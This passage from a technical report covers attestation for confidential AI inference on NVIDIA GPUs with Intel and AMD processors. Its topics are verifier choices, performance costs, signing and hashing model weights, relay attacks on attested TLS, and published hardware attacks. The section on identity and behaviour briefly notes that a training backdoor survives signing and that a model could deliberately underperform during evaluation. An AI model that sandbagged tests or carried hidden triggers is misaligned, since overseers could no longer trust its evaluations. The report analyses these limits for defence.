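It is harder to show that the GPUs are attached to the attested virtual machine. Intel's client software collects the processor's evidence and the GPUs' evidence independently, and both can be valid even if they come from different machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how Targon, a service that runs virtual machines on other people's hardware, links the two more closely. The virtual machine gets the GPUs' signed report and puts it, along with details of the machine, in the field of the TDX evidence that it can fill in itself (presumably as a hash, since the field is short). The processor then signs the evidence, so nobody can later pair the GPU report with a different virtual machine's evidence.

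But the processor doesn't check what the virtual machine puts in that field, so altered software could insert a report from a GPU elsewhere. The link can therefore be trusted only if the launch measurement shows that the software collecting the reports is the approved version.

### Who checks the evidence

The developer can choose who judges the GPUs' evidence, but every option relies on NVIDIA to some extent.

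| Verifier | Whose judgement the developer relies on | What NVIDIA still provides |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA's | The judgement, reference manifests and revocation data |
| Local verifier inside the virtual machine | The virtual machine's own software | Reference manifests and revocation data |
| Local verifier on the developer's computers | The developer's own | Reference manifests and revocation data |
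| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's for the processor, and normally NVIDIA's for the GPUs | The GPU judgement, reference manifests and revocation data |

NVIDIA's remote service is the simplest option, but it lets the company that made the GPU and wrote its firmware also decide whether the GPU passes attestation.

With a local verifier, NVIDIA no longer makes that decision. But if the verifier runs inside the machine being checked, a remote developer has to confirm that nobody altered it. It seems better for the developer to run the verifier on its own computers, which should be possible because NVIDIA's software accepts evidence from a file. The people who own the weights can then also see the rules for accepting a GPU.

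Intel Trust Authority checks the TDX evidence and forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA's service. It then verifies NVIDIA's signed result and includes it in its own. The developer has only one result to check but must trust both companies. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier that doesn't send the evidence to NVIDIA's service, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status.

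None of these options would protect the developer if someone stole the keys NVIDIA uses to sign its devices' certificates, firmware and manifests. The choice of verifier matters more for outages, mistakes and tampering at the service.

### Differences between GPU generations

The checks described so far need extra precautions that vary by GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs and extended it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations.

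| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin (NVL72 system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected system | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight | 72, with 36 processors |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Probably unencrypted | Sources disagree | NVIDIA says "protected" |

On Hopper, the mode for several GPUs is called Protected PCIe. NVIDIA supports it only when all eight GPUs and four switches in a server belong to one virtual machine, presumably because a GPU left outside would still be connected to the same unencrypted links. These links, called NVLink, carry intermediate results of the model's calculations. NVIDIA left them unencrypted to improve performance. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attack could expose this traffic, though equipment for reading NVLink may be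 hard to obtain. In the hospital's case, the developer therefore has to trust everyone who can open the server.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, which removes that exposure. Its hardware can also encrypt the PCIe connection directly, without bounce buffers, if the processor and the software support it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found in June 2026 that this support had not yet shipped for the system tested.

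The published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's main memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say that the H100 doesn't and that its successor, the B100, does. *C8s* goes further and describes memory encryption as part of NVIDIA's confidential mode in general. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which covers Hopper and Blackwell together, is unclear. It mentions in passing that the hypervisor can't reach the keys used to encrypt the memories of the virtual machine and the GPU, which implies that GPU memory is encrypted. But its account of how the GPU protects data describes encrypted connections and blocked outside access, not encryption of the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA lists encrypted memory for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, but that is a workstation and server card with memory chips outside the processor's package.

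The evidence is mixed, so developers shouldn't count on data-centre Blackwell GPUs to encrypt their memory. Whether the memory is encrypted may make little practical difference, because it sits in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues say that trying to probe inside the package is likely to destroy the chip.

NVIDIA claims that Rubin has a single security domain spanning 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts all of those connections. NVIDIA says major manufacturers are now producing the system at full scale. A verifier would have to account for 72 distinct GPUs, whereas one request to Intel's service covers at most eight.

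### Performance costs

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Their work is independent of NVIDIA, but judging by its name, their company probably has an interest in showing that confidential computing causes little slowdown. They measured output in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

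| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched serving software | Under 1% of throughput |
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34% to 39% |
| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps take 10% to 13% longer |

The figure of under 1% slightly understates the overhead. When the researchers varied the lengths of prompts and answers on a patched single-GPU server, the median overhead was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. One training run with lower-precision numbers took 24% longer per step, well above the headline range.

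The GPU's calculations hardly slow down at all. The cost comes from communication, partly because the driver has to send each instruction to start work over an encrypted channel. That took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing on and 3.45 with it off, a difference of about 12.3. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 such instructions for each step of generating text, which predicts a delay of

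185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds per step.

The measured step went from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, as predicted. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many instructions into one.

The loss of 34% to 39% comes instead from copying new tokens back from the GPU. Serving software normally copies each token while the next calculation runs. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. A patch moves the copying to a separate thread, but in June 2026 it was not yet standard in the main serving programs.

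With several GPUs, encryption on NVLink adds overhead that patches can't remove. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, before the first token of the answer appears. The overhead per token is therefore highest for short answers, which have fewer tokens to spread it over.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on newer B300 GPUs, using patched serving software, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the fourteen settings lost 2% or less, so 98% is close to the best case. On the older H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4% to 8% with a small model on one GPU. The two sets of results agree fairly well, and someone planning a well-configured inference server could reasonably expect to lose a few per cent.

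These figures leave out the time needed to start the system. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once at start-up and doesn't delay individual requests. Some operators repeat it. Targon, for example, does so about every 72 minutes.

Loading the weights is also much slower, because they cross the encrypted PCIe connection. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfer speeds to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. This hardly matters to the hospital if it loads one model and leaves it running, but an operator who keeps switching models faces the delay at every switch. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in turn on one H100, and throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off.

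## Showing which model and which serving code are loaded

The hospital's server could pass every check described so far and still run the wrong model. A GPU's evidence covers its firmware and settings, but the weights reach it later as ordinary data, so an operator can swap an expensive model for a cheap one without changing any of the GPU's measurements.

Authenticated encryption gives the model's developer some protection, because decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted weights. But software that has the key could still answer from a different model. The doctors who use the model never handle the key, and they can't tell which model answered unless the evidence identifies it. Identifying the model in the evidence takes four more steps.

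1. The developer hashes the weights.
2. The developer puts that hash in a manifest, a list of files and their hashes, and signs it. The manifest also covers the configuration, the chat template, the image of the serving software and the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model reads.
3. When the model loads, a program inside the confidential virtual machine hashes the files and compares them with the manifest.
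4. That program puts the manifest's hash into the evidence, for example by extending one of the registers that TDX provides for measurements after launch.

The launch measurement has to cover the loading program, because an altered version could record the approved hash while loading something else.

If the server has only encrypted weights, the loading program can't hash the decrypted weights until it has the decryption key, so the evidence it sends to get the key can't include their hash. The developer can release the key based on the launch measurement, then ask for new evidence once the model has loaded.

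Someone may also interfere after launch. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. In its design, a kernel module included in the boot measurements hashes the running AI application and signs the result. A separate key service then sends decryption keys only to an application whose hash matches the policy. The module also disables memory dumps, which would otherwise let the administrator copy the keys. On an H200 GPU, the design added no measurable delay compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The confidential virtual machine itself had 35% to 63% lower throughput than an unprotected one, while well-tuned servers lose only a few per cent.

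### Hashing the weights in pieces

An ordinary hash function works through a file from start to finish, which is slow for a large model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a server's main processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes of weights with SHA-256, a standard hash function. At the 3.5 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured, sending the same weights over the encrypted link to a Blackwell GPU would take about half a minute.

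A Merkle tree lets a computer hash many pieces at the same time. If the developer splits the weights into four shards, the computer hashes each shard separately. It then joins the hashes of shards 1 and 2 and hashes the result, and does the same for shards 3 and 4. It joins and hashes those two values to get the root, which stands for the whole model.

This example again replaces the real hash with a toy rule that combines two neighbouring values as (7 × left + right) mod 101. The right-hand column shows what happens when someone alters shard 3.

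| | Original model | Shard 3 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of shard 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Hash of shard 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Hash of shard 3 | 45 | 46 |
| Hash of shard 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Shards 1 and 2 combined | 13 | 13 |
| Shards 3 and 4 combined | 72 | 79 |
| Root | 62 | 69 |

The root changes from 62 to 69, and a checker who has the original tree can follow the differences down to shard 3. If the developer changes that shard in a legitimate update, the computer rehashes only that shard and redoes two of the three combinations. A GPU that holds only shard 3 can also check it against the root if it has the hash of shard 4 (60) and the combined value for shards 1 and 2 (13).

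The root also depends on how the developer divided the file. Someone who split the same weights into eight pieces would get a different root, so the manifest has to record the size and order of the pieces.

Two research groups published ways to do this hashing on the GPU in October 2025. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes a model in blocks of 8,192 bytes after it has reached GPU memory. One reason for hashing it there is that some servers copy weights directly from storage to the GPU, so the main processor never handles them. Gan and Ghodsi tested five models, with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on a workstation GPU. Their fastest version of the Merkle tree was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a 64-core processor. The top figure is for the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, it was at most about 30 times as fast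 on that GPU.

These ratios probably overstate the GPU's contribution because the comparison software hashed each model sequentially. A Merkle tree would also have let the 64 cores share the work.

The method needs little extra memory if the GPU hashes the weights in place. The largest model took up 8.6 gigabytes, and hashing it this way needed another 54 megabytes. Copying the weights into one continuous block first would have doubled the memory. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds. Gan and Ghodsi also offer a version that hashes each layer separately. It is usually slower, but it can show which layers fine-tuning changed.

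Sentry assumes that the machine running the check can be trusted, so a remote developer would need the launch measurement to cover the checking program too.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, designed their system for models of more than 100 gigabytes. A GPU without enough memory for the whole model hashes it in chunks, or several GPUs each hash a part. The GPU that will run the weights also hashes them, which is meant to prevent an attacker from replacing them between the check and their use. But the paper's sample code still allows such a replacement, because it reads the file once to hash it and again to load it. Spoczynski and Melara say their method cuts verification from minutes to seconds, but the paper's performance section has no measurements, and they leave hardware attestation for future work. Gan and Ghodsi's results are better evidence that GPU hashing is practical, though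 they may not apply to much larger models spread across several GPUs.

### What a signature adds to a hash

Someone who replaces the weights on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside them, but can't sign the new hash with the developer's key. A signature therefore lets the recipient check the weights wherever the file came from.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which a single signature covers a list of every file in a bundle and its hash. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. Checking the signature and hashes would detect Fogel and colleagues'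 attack, which altered only a chat template, if the original template was in the signed bundle.

The recipient must still know which signer to expect, because anyone can sign a model under their own name. The OpenSSF software can use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that ties each signature to an identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training system gets a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. A rogue employee could still sign a bad model in the company's name, but colleagues who monitor the log would see the entry.

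A model's signature, like an old bootloader's, stays valid after the developer finds a fault. To confirm that the current version is loaded, a verifier therefore has to check for the current manifest's hash as well as the right signer.

### What an approved hash stands for

Outsiders can learn what the approved software does from published source code if they can confirm that the measured program came from that source. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file with the same hash. Without one, outsiders have to analyse the compiled program, which is much harder. Even a reproducible image may contain hundreds of third-party packages, so inspectors also need a component list, which a later section covers.

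An operator could still show inspectors one version and run another for selected users. A public append-only log makes this difficult. The operator adds each version's measurement to the log before using that version, and users' devices reject any server whose measurement isn't there. The log is typically a Merkle tree, so altering or deleting an old entry changes the root hash. According to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design, someone other than the operator should host the log, because otherwise an attacker who compromised the operator could rewrite it. The log can't prevent an operator from running malicious code, but it leaves a permanent record that inspectors can find.

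These methods are less useful for weights. Training involves randomness, and few outsiders have the data or computers to repeat it, so outsiders can't rebuild a large model and compare hashes. A log could show that every user gets the same weights, but not how the developer produced them.

### Four services in use

Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offer services that process private data on attested servers. The services differ in what outsiders can check.

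| Service | What the company publishes | Who can inspect it | What the user's side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all code, the compiled software and some source code | Anyone | That the server's measurements match an entry in a public log |
| Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | Hashes of its server programs | Anyone can see the hashes; a security company reviewed parts of the system | That the server can use a known Google key |
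| Meta Private Processing | The virtual machine's compiled image (promised) | Researchers | That the server's code meets Meta's transparency guarantee |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Expected measurements and, according to Cohere, source code | Anyone, according to Cohere | The server's evidence, or Intel's signed verdict on it |

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says an iPhone or Mac encrypts each request so that only servers whose software matches the log can read it. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so a version may be in use before anyone outside the company can inspect it. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, but Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says they do so with demonstration models.

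*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found differences between the service and its documentation. It notes that Apple's builds are not reproducible and that only part of the source is public. In the researchers' tests, Apple's servers accepted one type of login token with an invalid signature, even though the published source contains code to check it. The researchers still needed a second, valid token to get in. A setting may explain why the invalid token was accepted. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, lists an appendix on settings that can change while the system runs. Measuring the code alone wouldn't reveal a change to those settings.

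Dittmar and colleagues also had to judge from experiments whether Apple had changed its model. They concluded that it stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new model had been announced in January.

Apple extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only record of all the hardware involved. The company requires evidence from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust for components that could leak user data. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

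Google's design requires users to trust Google more. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, which Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. A user's phone encrypts data with a Google public key that it already has. A Google service decrypts the data only after another internal Google system has checked the server's evidence, so the phone never checks that evidence itself. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. Their review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

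Less detail is available about Meta's service. sysdesign-wiki quotes the company as promising to give researchers its virtual machine image so they can verify it independently. The next section covers a flaw in how the service set up its connections.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy program that runs on the customer's side and sends no data until the checks pass. On AMD servers, the proxy checks the processor's evidence itself and relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On Intel servers, it accepts a signed result from Intel Trust Authority. The expected measurements come from signed releases in a public repository. Cohere says its code is open source and reproducibly built, so customers can rebuild it and compare the hashes.

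If that is right, Cohere's customers can check more about the code than users of the other services can. Apple's service has had more independent testing, which found differences that Apple's published material didn't reveal.

Measurements may cover the serving code but not the model's weights. Apple says that its model files have the same integrity protection as its code. Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, container policy and "inference workload" among its measurements, but it doesn't say whether the workload includes the weights.

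### Linking test results to a model

Suppose an auditor has tested the developer's model, and the hospital wants to know that its server runs the model that passed. The developer won't publish the weights, and the auditor won't publish the test questions because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the tests inside a TEE, so that neither has to show its material to the other.

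The TEE starts from a public image. After checking its evidence, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, which stops the test code or the model from interfering with the measurements. It then releases one overall result. Signed evidence links that result to the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and goes into a public log.

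When someone later wants to use the model, a TEE loads it and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with evidence linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The prototype used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

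| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 processor cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper gives 21.7, but this matches the ratio for four ordinary cores without a TEE (2.61 / 0.12). Most of the extra cost comes from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that confidential GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. That estimate now looks cautious, since confidential mode usually adds only a few per cent overhead on a well-configured GPU server.

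The design lets a TEE certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, and treats an audit of the compressed model as approximately valid for the original. But the certification doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and the prototype's results are a reason to doubt that they do. The compressed model scored 51.4% in the TEE, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on the GPU. A difference in context size (how much text the model can take in at once) may explain part of the gap.

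### Identity and behaviour

Attestation can identify the files and code on a server, but it can't show that a model is safe, accurate or free of hidden behaviour. If someone plants a backdoor during training, before the developer hashes and signs the weights, every copy will contain the backdoor and still match the manifest. An attested test gives information about the model's behaviour only on the questions in the test. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also deliberately underperform during an evaluation.

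A model's behaviour also depends on what the server adds to it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model responds without altering the original file. The hash of the base model stays the same if someone at the hospital adds an adapter while the server is running, or changes the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) or the documents the server retrieves to help the model answer. The evidence covers these additions only if measured code hashes them and includes the hashes. Spoczynski and Melara say that current attestation systems can't do this for a whole combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while still verifying each part efficiently.

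Adapters and system prompts are fixed files, so the developer can list the approved ones in the manifest, and the serving software can refuse any others. Retrieved documents, such as patient records, change too often for an approved list. The serving software could instead hash the documents used for each answer and sign the result. An investigator could then confirm which documents the model had used.

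## When signed evidence is forged or comes from another machine

The checks described so far rely on the assumptions that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection and that only genuine hardware in the reported state can sign it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways to violate both.

### Tying evidence to a connection

A doctor's computer would normally reach the hospital's server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the server shows a certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and agrees on new encryption keys with the doctor's computer (the client). The certificate shows whose server it is, and the attestation evidence shows that some machine is running the approved software. If the certificate and the evidence concern different machines, the client can check both correctly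 and still send patient records to an attacker.

This can happen when an attacker's computer sits between the client and the server. That computer can pass the client's nonce to the genuine server and the evidence back to the client, so the evidence is authentic and recent. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the attacker can also forward each request to the genuine server and return the real answer. The doctor would then notice nothing wrong.

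A model key is less exposed to this kind of relay, because the developer can encrypt it with a public key that the evidence authenticates. For a long exchange of prompts and answers, the evidence needs to contain something unique to the client's connection. Engineers call this approach attested TLS.

A small example shows what the evidence should contain. In TLS, the two sides usually agree on a secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as NVIDIA's driver and GPU do. Each side picks a private number and sends the other side 2 raised to that power. In this example, every result is the remainder after dividing by 101. If the client picks 7, it sends 27, and if the server picks 5, it sends 32. The client raises 32 to the power 7, the server raises 27 to the power 5, and both get 39. With the very large numbers used in practice, nobody watching the network can work out the secret.

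A computer in the middle therefore has to run a separate exchange with each side. Suppose it picks 9 for its exchange with the client and 3 for its exchange with the server.

| Value the evidence could include | Direct connection | Computer in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Client's nonce | Same on both sides | Same on both sides |
| Key in the server's certificate | Same on both sides | Same on both sides, if the attacker has a copy of the private key |
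| Shared secret | 39 on both sides | 90 for the client, 44 for the server |

Only the shared secret reveals the relay in every case. In a real protocol, the evidence would include a value derived from the secret, never the secret itself.

### Seven methods that failed

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports a formal analysis of seven methods of tying evidence to a TLS connection, none of which prevented relays. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The methods put a TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or some combination of these into the evidence.

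All seven methods produce the evidence during the handshake, before the client and server have derived the keys that will encrypt the prompts, so the evidence can't refer to those keys. The researchers conclude that attestation inside the handshake may never be enough to protect the data that follows.

Sardar and colleagues reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 the public catalogue of software flaws listed it as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry is for Cocos AI, whose version 0.8.2 combined the attestation nonce with the server's public key. They found the same combination in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, in a project adopted by an industry group and in an updated specification from Meta. The industry group's project was archived in July 2026, and another company, Privasys, moved to a different design in September.

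In the same month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp. Edgeless Systems has published notices about its own flaws, but the researchers' list of vendor acknowledgements doesn't include Meta, so the finding about Meta is the researchers' own assessment.

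The researchers' document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper without the standing of a standard, and it argues for one side of an unresolved dispute. It lists 14 published entries for flaws of this kind, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw. It compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on hardware and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because TEE.fail, a serious hardware attack described below, has no score. The formal result has better support, because other participants in the standards group reproduced it, some with their own models.

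### What a relay attacker needs

If the evidence contains only a nonce, an attacker positioned between the client and the server needs little more than a certificate that the client will accept. If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the confidential virtual machine.

That key could leak through a bug in the serving software, or the virtual machine could generate a key that an attacker can guess. As an example, Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where an instruction for generating random numbers could report success while returning values that weren't random enough. They add that this flaw doesn't show that any particular attested TLS system had weak keys.

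Gu, Chen and colleagues analyse two ways to carry out a relay attack. In both, the attacker must first pass the client's check of the server's identity, for example with a stolen certificate key. In one, the attacker also has a genuine TEE that the client's policy accepts and a way to read the requests that reach it. In the other, the attacker has copied the secret that the evidence attests to, and can then use an ordinary computer instead of a TEE.

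Some designs use the same key to identify the server and to link the evidence to the connection. An attacker who steals that key can use the second route until the operator replaces the key. Separate keys are safer, especially if the one in the evidence lasts for only one connection.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to move attestation to just after the handshake. The server can then put a value derived from the finished connection's secret into the evidence, and the client can compare that value with its own. In the toy example, the client would expect evidence based on 90 and receive evidence based on 44.

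The client must not send anything private until this comparison succeeds. The encrypted connection already works before the comparison finishes, so an application that starts sending as soon as the connection opens would send its first requests to the attacker. The same rule applies to the model's key and any passwords the server needs.

A competing proposal keeps attestation in the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the second round may prevent relays, but argue that it makes the first unnecessary. Many uses need repeated attestation anyway, and a client that needs only one check can make it straight after the handshake. Their argument seems right unless the first round protects something that the second can't. They report that participants in the standards group have asked the proposal's supporters what that would be.

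TLSLatch, a design by Gu, Chen and colleagues, enforces the waiting period without changing the application. Software on the server attests that the public value in the current key exchange came from inside the protected virtual machine. Software on the client holds back outgoing data until it has checked this, then lets the ordinary TLS connection continue. In the toy example, the client would have received 7 from the computer in the middle, but the genuine server's evidence would cover 32. A stolen certificate key alone would not make the two values match.

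The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server using confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. With TLSLatch, 1-kilobyte requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an open-source gateway that runs one TLS connection inside another. Transfers of 64 megabytes took 44% to 82% less time than with the method used by Alibaba's confidential AI service. Both comparisons are with other protected designs, so they don't measure how much TLSLatch slows down ordinary TLS.

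TLSLatch still assumes that nobody can forge the evidence. If an attacker can, the forged evidence can vouch for any connection the attacker chooses.

### Four attacks on the hardware

Four attacks published since October 2025 undermine the hardware that produces the evidence or protects the keys. Two require someone to open the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reads traffic between the processor and its memory, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that interferes with that traffic. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) and *SKYFALL* describe the other two, which researchers demonstrated on AMD processors.

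| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | Could attestation be forged? | Vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Control of the server's software, and physical access | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA confidential computing that relies on TDX | Yes, on Intel | Intel and AMD call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software, and brief physical access | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, on Intel TDX | Intel and AMD call it out of scope; a simple software patch isn't feasible |
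| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP; shown on one Zen 5 chip, with Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Yes | AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned platform firmware for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | No, but it can leak secrets | AMD lists processor microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned platform firmware for November |

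The platform firmware goes to server makers first, so the hospital has to wait for its own manufacturer's BIOS update.

TEE.fail is the most troubling of these attacks for someone checking evidence remotely. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's own attestation system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without any TEE, on any processor. An attacker therefore needs physical access to only one suitable server, which doesn't have to be the hospital's. The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

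Chuang and colleagues also used an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, and ran GPU work unprotected while passing both checks. Targon puts the GPUs' report inside the TDX evidence to link the two, but this attack defeats that link because an attacker who can sign TDX evidence can put any GPU report in it. On AMD's processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not report forging AMD's attestation.

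DDRop exploits a missing check in memory encryption. The processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. A nonce doesn't help, because it only shows that the evidence is fresh. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the device used in the attack costs under $200. On Intel TDX, the researchers changed a stored launch measurement, so a virtual machine controlled by an attacker could pass as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's technology as more limited.

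The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers behind Mior made the signed reports for a malicious virtual machine describe a harmless image. In another test, they read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. An AI server is likely to already contain a device suitable for the attack, and the server's operators normally control its hypervisor and BIOS.

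Skyfall's researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine that they had changed to make the key easier to catch. They say an attacker could instead use a known technique to run the virtual machine one step at a time. Skyfall can't forge a report, but a leaked TLS private key is what an attacker needs for some of the relays described above.

### Whether physical attacks count

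AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel explains elsewhere that its type of memory encryption doesn't offer protection against attacks that use a device on the memory connection.

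The chip makers do take responsibility for some attacks by the operator. AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so it covers Mior, and AMD is fixing the flaw. AMD also released fixes for the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack needs physical access and so falls outside the threat model. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, however, AMD declines to fix another physical attack. AMD doesn't explain the difference, but firmware is much easier to change than a processor's memory encryption.

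Customers often buy TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, who usually has physical access to the hardware. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the technology as separating who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. A security veteran quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* called physical access "the entire point" and was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude it from their threat models.

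Chip makers design server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several such systems. In one, a dishonest operator could have extracted secrets and profited from advance knowledge of transactions without detection.

The chip makers state their position clearly in their technical documents, and it makes sense for a customer who trusts a cloud company's buildings but not every administrator or neighbouring customer. It leaves someone who sends data to a stranger's machine with almost no protection. The hospital is somewhere in between. Attestation can protect the developer's weights from an administrator working over the network, but a member of staff who can open the server and control its software may be able to get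 past it.

### Revoking keys and requiring updates

Physical security is the most direct defense against TEE.fail and DDRop. Locked racks, cameras and records of who opens a server make it harder to install a device on the hospital's machine. But they can't stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a server elsewhere if the developer accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor.

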